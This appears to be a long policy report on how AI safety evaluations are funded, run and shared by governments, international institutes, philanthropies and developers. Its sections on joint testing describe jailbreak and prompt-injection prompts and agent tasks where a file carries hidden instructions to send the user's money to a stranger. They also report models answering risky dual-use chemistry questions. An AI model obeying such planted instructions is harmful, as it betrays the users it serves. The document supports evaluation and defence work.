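Some of the most important US testing has moved to the intelligence agencies. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers to voluntarily give it access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

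Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the order for giving one agency both jobs, because no outside expert can then catch the agency's mistakes. The order also has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have security clearances and suitable buildings, and they don't depend on developers' money. Liu accepts that this would take time and money but considers it manageable. Outside assessment would make mistakes less likely, though the public still wouldn't see the results.

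The order may also affect what other governments can test. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that a British minister confirmed in October 2026 that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This suggests that the institute's access to the newest American models depends partly on the cooperation of the US government, as well as on the companies.

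### DualChem and NIST's hidden data

CAISSI stopped publishing its own reports, but Scale AI has published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the centre. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or bad purposes, such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale and the centre announced a research agreement in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the first subject.

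DualChem's questions are ambiguous, so it measures both whether a model can answer and whether it recognises the risk. Most tests of harmful requests instead ask for something plainly dangerous, and a model passes by refusing. Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% confidence interval on a score of 67% is about plus or minus four percentage points, so the gap between typical and top models is real, but small gaps among the top models may be due to chance.

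The models were worse at judging risk than at chemistry. They often disagreed with experts about how severe a question's risk was, and they usually still answered when they noticed a possible dual use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, but found no such pattern. A developer could act on this finding without seeing any of the questions, for example by training its model to use its own risk estimate when deciding whether to answer.

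Scale keeps the questions hidden. The cost is shared mainly between Scale, which supplied experience in building tests, and the government, which supplied knowledge of the risks. Scale says it could repeat the process in any subject the government chooses, and it has a commercial interest in doing so. Meta, whose models such a benchmark would be expected to cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The government should therefore keep its own copy of the questions and check some of the results itself.

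In July 2026 NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). NIST has tested face-recognition software in a similar way for many years. Companies submit their software, NIST runs all of it on the same set of photographs, and the public can compare the results. The companies have never seen the photographs, so they can't prepare for the exact test.

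Keeping test questions secret will be harder with large AI models. Face-recognition companies give NIST a program to run on its own machines, whereas leading AI developers usually sell access to a model on their servers. If NIST sends its hidden questions to those servers, the developer could record them, as it could with AILuminate's prompts. NIST could instead run models on government computers, which some developers might allow for a security test, or regularly replace the questions at extra cost.

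### Institutes elsewhere

Several other governments have founded institutes, and some have copied the British one. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, met government leaders in Australia in 2025, and Australia opened an institute the next year. In May 2026 the two institutes agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings. The table compares six bodies outside the UK, the US and Singapore. The funding figures are those each government announced at or near the start, so current budgets may differ.

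| Body | Funding | Testing | Legal power over developers | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission; about €9m offered to outside contractors in 2025 | Contracts cover weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control; joint exercises | Can demand access to a model, evaluate it and have the Commission impose fines | Guidelines, a code of practice for developers, joint results |
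| Japan | Through a state agency for information technology | Joint exercises | None | Guides to evaluation and red teaming, joint results |
| Canada | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Joint exercises; funded research | None | Research, joint results |
| South Korea | Through a state research institute | Joint exercises | The science ministry enforces the AI law, and the institute supports it | Research, joint results |
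| India | Part of the national IndiaAI Mission | Projects at universities and other partners | None | Research from those projects |
| Australia | A$29.9m, announced in 2025 | Joint work on evaluation methods | None; advises regulators | Joint results |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can ask a developer for documents. If those aren't enough to show that the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a risk to the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's servers or by other means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026.

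The AI Office has less practical experience than UK AISI. Its €9 million for outside testers is less than two months of UK AISI's planned budget. The UK has skilled testers but depends on companies' goodwill for access, while the EU has a right of access but is still buying much of the expertise to use it. In principle each could supply what the other lacks, but an investigation under the AI Act involves confidential material that the EU can't simply pass to the UK.

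The smaller institutes get most of their testing experience from joint exercises, in which several countries test the same models. For a country with a budget of a few million dollars a year, this is probably better value than building a full set of tests for biological weapons. But because these institutes work on the same tests together, they provide few independent second opinions.

### What outsiders save when the tests stay secret

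Suppose testing one model's hacking ability costs £300,000 and ten organisations want the results (these figures are invented). If each ran its own test, they would spend £3 million in total. If a government institute ran the test once and shared everything, the total would be £300,000. If the institute published only a summary, and this was enough for seven organisations, the other three would need to run their own tests to get the details. The total would then be £1.2 million, and two-thirds of the possible saving would remain.

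A power company deciding whether to strengthen its network needs to know that a model can complete a long attack on a corporate network, and it can learn this from UK AISI's post on Mythos. Other readers might have different questions. A smaller developer might want to compare its own model, an academic might want to know why attacks succeed, and a government might be deciding whether to rely on British results.

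In practice, those three often can't run the test because they can't get access to the unreleased model, so they save nothing and go without an answer. The seven gain more than the calculated savings, because they couldn't have bought the same information elsewhere. Secret tests on unreleased models are therefore better at producing knowledge that would otherwise not exist than at saving other people money.

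Keeping test tasks secret lowers the institute's own costs. Suppose a public set of hacking tasks costs £400,000 and becomes useless after a year because developers have trained on it. If a hidden set at the same price lasts four years, the annual cost falls to £100,000. Taxpayers get more testing for the same money, but outsiders benefit only if the institute publishes the extra results, which is why CAISSI's halt matters more than its small budget.

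Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Researchers found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 because they could read the tasks. Similar faults in a secret government test would remain until someone inside noticed them, and even fewer people can check a classified test. UK AISI has reduced this risk by publishing its software and many of its methods, so outsiders can at least criticise how it designs and scores a test.

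Institutes could share more without much danger, including hacking tasks that almost every new model can solve and old transcripts, after removing anything harmful. Smaller developers would get free tests written by experts, and researchers could check whether past scores were right. Questions about pathogens would have to stay secret, since they may be just as useful to an attacker five years later.

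## Joint testing by national institutes

An institute needs people who read Telugu to test whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Telugu. Few institutes have speakers of every language they need to test, so governments have pooled this kind of work since 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network has run three joint exercises.

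### The network's change of name

The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), members planned to work on the risks of synthetic content, on testing foundation models, and on risk assessments of advanced systems.

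Within days, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported doubts about the US institute's future and signs that the UK might not force developers to hand over models for testing. Slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, show that the network had no agreed chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, removed "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a way to help the science of measurement keep pace with AI, so that people trust the technology enough to adopt it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) emphasises different goals for the US: promoting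 innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a shift from a narrower focus on safety frameworks to rigorous methods.

The UK and the US, two of the network's leading members, had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year. The network's own change probably made little difference to the joint exercises, which had always concentrated on testing methods.

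### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024 the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same two public benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a reading test in which some questions have no answer (SQuAD 2.0). Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that both tests were probably too easy for leading models. That didn't matter much, because the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together.

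| Institute | Mathematics, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's replies and to the code that extracted its final answers. Singapore's error rate then fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test had caused more than 60% of the errors first attributed to the model.

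The differences on the reading test came from the prompts. The US had spent extra time tuning its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points above the UK's. Both scores may be valid, since the US score is closer to the model's best performance and the UK score is closer to what a user would get without much effort. The network's later guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), sensibly recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to vary the prompts if they want to know what each model is capable of.

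The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

### The multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the network first reported in February 2025. All the members except the US took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

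The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Of these, 400 came from AILuminate, 48 from a Japanese dataset and 251 from a Meta test of prompt injection, in which a prompt is written to override the model's instructions. Members produced more than 6,000 translations, using people and machines, and native speakers checked them. Singapore ran the prompts through Moonshot and sent the answers to the other members, who labelled those in their own languages. A third model also graded the answers, and the human label was used when the two differed.

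On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10–15 points of it. Results were weakest on jailbreaks. In Japan's own runs, prompt injection worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, the English answers were acceptable less often than those in the best-scoring other language, by 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

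The automatic grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French, 6.7% of the Korean, and at most 5% in each of the other four languages. Most often, a model had given a warning followed by harmful advice, and the grader did not flag the advice.

Japan's labels show how much a grader's misses can distort a comparison between models. On the 400 AILuminate prompts, human annotators found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other. The grader caught 41 and 11 of these, with no false alarms. This lowered the first model's measured harm rate from 20% to 10%, and the second's from 7.5% to under 3%. By the grader's count, the first model was 3.7 times as harmful as the second, compared with 2.7 times by the human count. The true disagreement between the grader and the annotators may be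 larger, because the annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked.

Translation also spoiled some prompts. A copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016. The models also sometimes answered in the wrong language. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin.

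### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The US again didn't take part in the agent exercise, which came out around the time of the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on hacking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the results without naming the models.

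In the first strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so they could do no real harm. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

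The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, far lower rates than those for chatbots in the multilingual exercise. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools, so the smaller agent's 77% failure rate is not the rate at which it behaved dangerously. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in technical failures.

An agent could also appear safe because it was incompetent. The smaller agent's pass rate on the leakage tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, thinks the agent was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France's team concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task, which would make such patterns easier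 to spot.

Two models also graded the agents' transcripts. They disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Some disagreements arose when an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders counted that as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some model graders passed it because the harm was incomplete.

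### How settings change a hacking score

In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in InterCode. Each model got ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | What the teams changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | E's InterCode score fell by 39%; F's barely changed |
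| Token limit | Doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Number of attempts | Up to ten | Uncertainty stopped falling after about five |
| Prompt | Added reasoning instructions or an example | No improvement |
| Tools | Removed the command-line or Python tool | Slightly lower scores but far more tokens |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. In the prompt comparison, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks with the standard prompt.

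The report's key findings identify Model F as the one sensitive to temperature, as does UK AISI's summary. The detailed analyses all point to Model E, so the labels seem to have been swapped. An evaluator who read only the summary would still learn to tune the temperature for each model, which is more useful than knowing which model was sensitive.

Without the Python tool on InterCode, the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line, but model E used 13 times as many tokens and model F used 120 times as many. Two institutes could therefore report similar scores after spending very different amounts.

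The result on token limits probably won't hold for newer models. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of more tokens, which fits UK AISI's later finding on computing caps. Model E reached its limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself.

Some attempts failed because of faults in the tasks. The instructions for one InterCode task referred to encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. Capable agents could often have worked around these problems, but the scores may still be too low.

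### Who did the work and what others can reuse

The agent exercise is the network's largest so far. The table shows how the members divided it.

| Member | Data leaks and fraud | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the strand and ran the main tests | – |
| UK | – | Led the strand and ran tests |
| EU | – | Ran tests and analysed transcripts |
| Australia | Checked English labels, translated, annotated | Ran tests and analysed transcripts |
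| Canada | Translated and annotated | Analysed transcripts |
| France | Wrote tasks, translated, annotated, tried another model and grading prompt | – |
| Japan | Checked English labels, translated, annotated | – |
| Kenya | Wrote fraud tasks, translated, annotated | Analysed transcripts |
| South Korea | Checked English labels, translated, annotated, tried other temperatures and model sizes | Analysed transcripts |
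| US | Didn't take part, but others used its version of Cybench | – |

This arrangement saves the most money on human labelling. The multilingual exercise had at least 6,700 prompts, including the English ones, and two models answered each of them. At $20 a label, a single institute would have paid about $270,000 to have all the answers checked, assuming it could find the annotators. Nine members splitting the work equally would each have paid about $30,000.

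A country doesn't need a large institute to join. Australia took part in both later exercises before it had opened a national institute. For the multilingual exercise, it drew on five outside organisations, including the University of New South Wales and Data61, part of the research agency CSIRO, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

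The multilingual prompts are public in Moonshot's repository, so a company can test its chatbot in Korean or Kiswahili without paying for translation. The network also reused its methods in the agent exercise, where it corrected a weakness of the multilingual exercise by using two graders instead of one and keeping their verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet.

### Agreed principles and open questions

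In February 2026 the network published eight principles, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. Depending on that purpose, they should try to measure a model's best performance or its performance in realistic use. Even when resources are limited, they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give the main findings in plain language and include estimates of uncertainty. Evaluators should also consider different languages and cultures.

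Careful evaluators probably do most of this already. The principles matter more to new evaluators and to officials who must judge whether someone else's report is sound. The pilot also gives some support to the advice on transcripts, since reading them together helped the three institutes find their errors.

Members left five questions open: how to prioritise limited money and staff, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems instead of just models, and whether evaluations should use risk models at all. The last is surprising because UK AISI, which coordinates the network, starts its own evaluations with a risk model. The objection to risk models was that some tests, such as those on public benchmarks, aren't meant to measure risk.

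By July, when the network met in Seoul, three members had published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France recommended first asking which decision a test will inform, then running cheap tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding jailbreaks and dangerous chemical, biological and hacking data. Singapore explained how to test a whole system under realistic conditions.

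The guide the network completed for the Seoul meeting deals mainly with automated tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover agents, attacks on safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or whether a model makes people better at harmful tasks. These are among the most important subjects for safety. According to the guide, it is still unclear whether cheaper, less compute-intensive versions of evaluations count as good practice, which is a pressing question for small institutes. The network plans to work on guidance for agents next.

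### Small samples, voluntary use and a less active US

The exercises are too small to rank languages reliably. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 percentage points. The larger agent passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. If the two sets of tasks were independent, that difference could be due to chance. Repeated runs would have helped, since about half the InterCode tasks in the hacking strand were solved on some attempts but not on others.

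The network has no common budget, so each exercise depends on what members are willing to contribute. Governments and developers don't have to act on the findings, and anonymous results make it harder for them to do so. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but don't say which did worse, so a company choosing between them learns little.

The US led the pilot but joined neither of the later exercises, so the other members ran the hacking tests without US staff and computing, which would have been especially useful there. The US has still influenced the network's methods. Its testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and the 2026 guide builds on NIST's guidance.

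Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, urged the network to choose urgent topics on which members could achieve more together than alone. The language work fits the second condition well. They also wanted members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous abilities, but none of the eight principles covers such frameworks.

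The network doesn't appear to have run a fourth exercise since July 2025. Its members have kept working together in smaller groups, as the UK and US institutes did on Kimi K3. Because that evaluation named the model, its results were more useful to outsiders than the anonymous scores from the larger exercises.

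## Grants, prizes, industry funds and developer-paid audits

For its hacking exercise, the international network used benchmarks that outsiders had already built. One of them, Cybench, came from Stanford University researchers who had a $2.9 million grant.

The timing of payment affects who can do this work. A grant pays a team before it starts, so the funder bears the loss if the project fails. Teams competing for a prize cover their own costs and hope to win. Under a bounty, the buyer pays a set sum for each task it accepts. In a developer-paid audit, the developer pays an evaluator to examine its own models, and the evaluator usually wants to be hired again.

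### Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. It expected to give each project $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years, including money for computing. It had awarded $25 million by the time it closed the call in July 2024.

Each team had to produce a set of tasks and test at least one agent on them. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that people do in their jobs, since success in a video game shows little about how an agent could affect the economy. It wanted the hardest tasks to take an expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improve, because several earlier benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% with little warning.

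In return, it would accept benchmarks that needed human graders, cost thousands of dollars per task to run, or had only ten or twenty tasks. That was reasonable for a funder trying to find out whether agents are dangerous, but it makes the benchmarks harder to share. Every organisation that adopts an expensive benchmark has to pay to run it, and twenty tasks are too few to distinguish between two similar models.

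The call excluded tests of a model's values, its fairness, or whether it refuses harmful requests. Open Philanthropy wanted to know what agents could do when they tried. It also considered whether hard benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, presumably by giving developers a target, and decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists many of the awards. Three of them paid for hacking benchmarks. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2,937,000 for the Stanford team, and Good Ventures lists $2,077,350 for New York University. The University of Maryland received $1,721,079, according to Open Philanthropy. Although sharing is supposed to end duplication, three different benchmarks could easily be worth having because a model's performance varies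 so much from one area of hacking to another.

Other grants funded tests of AI in biology, scientific research and office work. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, received $2,946,250 for biology benchmarks (Good Ventures, *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*). Good Ventures also lists $1.7 million for the Center for Open Science to test whether models can evaluate and replicate research. Open Philanthropy gave Carnegie Mellon University $547,452 for a test of web-based tasks that accountants, managers and software engineers do. These six grants account for nearly half of the $25 million.

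### From a grant to a government test

Andy Zhang, a Stanford law student, created Cybench with a team of computer science students, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize*. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, the hardest of which take people days to solve. The grant money comes to about $73,000 per task, though the grant may have paid for other work too.

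Governments quickly began using Cybench. The British and American institutes included it in their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*. Anthropic has also used it, and in 2025 the EU and Australia ran it alongside the UK in the network's hacking exercise. If each of those five organisations had spent $2.9 million on its own test, the total would have been $14.7 million. They probably wouldn't have spent that much, so the benefit is that most of them got a test they would otherwise have gone without.

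LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's biology benchmark, also began with a grant. FutureHouse published 80% of the questions and kept the rest private so that it could detect models that had trained on the public ones. The British and American institutes used LAB-Bench on the same two models. Less than a year after FutureHouse got the grant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of the benchmark's five categories.

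Open Philanthropy announced a second call in February 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. This time it wanted tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research or escaping human oversight. It asked for tasks that would challenge the world's best experts for days, and for tests on which a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Earlier tests could mostly show only that a weak model was safe. Cybench, for example, doesn't directly test whether a model can find important, previously unknown software flaws.

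The second call also covered research on evaluation methods and ways for outsiders to test models securely. Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on the first form, and expected that those invited to submit a full proposal would need another two to six hours. That is little paperwork for a grant of up to $5 million, and it helps small teams without fundraising staff.

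### Prizes and bounties

The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition for AI safety benchmarks, from March 2024 to April 2025, with $250,000 in prizes from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It drew nearly 100 entries. Judges looked for benchmarks that measured safety clearly, gave results that were easy to evaluate, and would be beneficial to make progress on. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each, according to the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

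Cybench won one of the top prizes, which was worth less than 2% of its grant. AgentDojo, the test of whether attackers can hijack an agent, won another. Winners of smaller prizes included CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit 40 critical flaws in real web software, and BioLP-bench, which asks models to find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures.

The prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry, far too little to finance a serious benchmark. A prize like this rewards people whose universities or donors have already paid them, and it makes good work better known. The organisers also required entrants to publish their code and data unless the material was dangerous, so the results are open to everyone. But the Center for AI Safety excluded any benchmark released before the competition opened, so someone who repaired an older test that governments relied on could not win a prize for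 that work.

METR and UK AISI have instead paid bounties for tasks that outsiders wrote. Bounties can attract people who would never apply for a grant, such as a professional hacker with one good idea and a weekend to work on it. METR also published a standard task format so that research groups could exchange tasks, and UK AISI was using it by the time of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call. Both bounty programmes had closed by early 2025.

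A bounty leaves the buyer with more work than the price of a task suggests. Suppose the buyer pays $3,000 for each accepted task, spends two days checking each submission at $800 a day, and accepts one submission in four (invented figures). Checking then costs $6,400 per accepted task, more than twice the bounty. The buyer must also make sure that the tasks together cover the whole route to harm, because each author thinks about only one task.

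### The AI Safety Fund

Developers can also put money into a common fund and let someone else choose the projects. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and helped set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Schmidt Sciences, two other foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The fund has just over $10 million in total, about what the US government's testing centre receives in a year.

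The fund made its first grants in April 2024 and has since paid for two benchmarks that other organisations could share. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as 322 questions about problems in virus research, many with photographs from real experiments. Developers, regulators and academic safety researchers can use it. The other, from the company Nemesys Insights, is a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. In June 2025 the forum was still reviewing whether these prompts would be safe to release.

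A second round, announced in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, Nemesys and Apollo Research among the recipients. FAR.AI also received a grant, seven months before it published its leaderboard of safeguards. Three of the four companies on that leaderboard finance the fund. The fourth, xAI, came last, but Google did almost as badly, so the ranking is weak evidence of favouritism. FAR.AI should still have mentioned the grant when it published the leaderboard.

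The AI Safety Fund supports research only on models that developers have already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This leaves a large gap, because a grantee can build a test for dangerous biological capabilities, but the grant doesn't help it run that test on a new model before the public gets access.

Competitors can also share the cost of work that none of them would want to pay for alone. In 2025, the forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio agreed to fund a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out expert procedures. Every developer needs to know this, and benchmarks of written questions can't measure it. One group would have an AI model and the internet, and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to publish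 them.

The fund has become less independent since it began. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit unconnected with Meridian Labs, ran it until 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum then took over, so the developers' own organisation now manages grants to the people who test their models. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems.

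### Grants from the UK government

UK AISI funds outside researchers as well as testing models itself. Its Systemic Safety Grants support research on using AI safely across the economy. The first phase offered around 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. UK AISI has also run a £5 million Challenge Fund for safety and security research.

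The Alignment Project is much larger, at £27 million. OpenAI provides £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, according to the government announcement reproduced by Granted AI, which is awkward because UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models. The government chose the first 60 projects from more than 800 applications in February 2026. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that these projects received the entire £27 million, but the announcement says only that the fund will make that amount available, and that a second round is planned for the summer.

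The announcement doesn't give a separate figure for evaluation. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Some of that work will probably produce new ways to test models, but counting the £27 million as spending on shared tests would be a mistake.

| Programme | Money | Dates | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
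| Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks | $25m | November 2023 to July 2024 | Cybench, LAB-Bench and others |
| Open Philanthropy's call on capability evaluations | $200,000 to $5m per grant | February to April 2025 | Sought harder benchmarks, better methods and secure access |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | March 2024 to April 2025 | Eight winners |
| METR and UK AISI bounties | Paid per task | Closed by early 2025 | Tasks for testing agents |
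| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Since October 2023 | Two biology benchmarks; 11 projects in the second round |
| UK Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m, with £4m in the first phase | Announced in May 2024 | About 20 projects planned for the first phase |
| UK Alignment Project | £27m | First grants in February 2026 | 60 projects, mostly not on evaluation |

### Who pays for upkeep

Most of these programmes paid for new work. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call required grantees to build a new benchmark but not to maintain it. The AI Safety Fund's calls on biology and hacking offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of a year or less, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. A team would need other funding to fix its benchmark after the project ended.

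Funders do pay for some upkeep, though much less than for new work. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $250,000 for an extra engineer on HELM. Its 2025 call also invited people to move good existing tests into Inspect and to build better sandboxes and graders. Private donors kept Inspect Evals going for three months when its government contract shrank.

The grant announcements give a sum and a purpose, but don't show whether anyone still uses the finished benchmark. At least two of the winners, Cybench and AgentDojo, were still in Inspect Evals in 2026, but UK taxpayers and volunteers had supported most of the upkeep there, not the original funders. A benchmark can also still run but be nearly useless for testing a new model, as parts of LAB-Bench were within a year. Funders who want to know what their money achieved should ask grantees to report each year whether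 the test still runs, who has used it and what the best model scores.

Upkeep would be cheap compared with the original grants. If Open Philanthropy had set aside 5% of its $25 million, that $1.25 million would have covered the whole Inspect Evals library for more than two and a half years at its late-2025 budget. The library holds many benchmarks that Open Philanthropy didn't fund, so other donors would have had reason to share the cost.

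Other fields have started to pay for this. In May 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, opened a fund to sustain the free software that scientists depend on, with $20 million from the research funders Biohub and Wellcome. The fund will start with the life sciences, and maintainers of existing software can apply (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery*, 2026). A similar fund for AI evaluation could be much smaller.

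### Developers that pay for their own audits

AI companies have far more money than any of these donors, and they already hire some outside evaluators. A developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, which no donor can, and can fix problems before release. But the developer also decides which risks the evaluator looks at and for how long. Some evaluators avoid this money for certain work, as Gray Swan does for its public leaderboard, but a small nonprofit has no other product to bring in income.

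Illinois will soon make some of this spending compulsory under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the laws in California and New York, which don't require audits. The Act applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

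From January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rules. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on site without taking notes.

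The audit checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including whether it followed its own published safety framework, but not whether the model is dangerous. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the requirement relatively modest for this reason and argues that it will only work if developers write concrete frameworks. A company that promises to "consider appropriate testing" could pass easily, while one that promises to run ten specific tests and runs nine could get a critical report.

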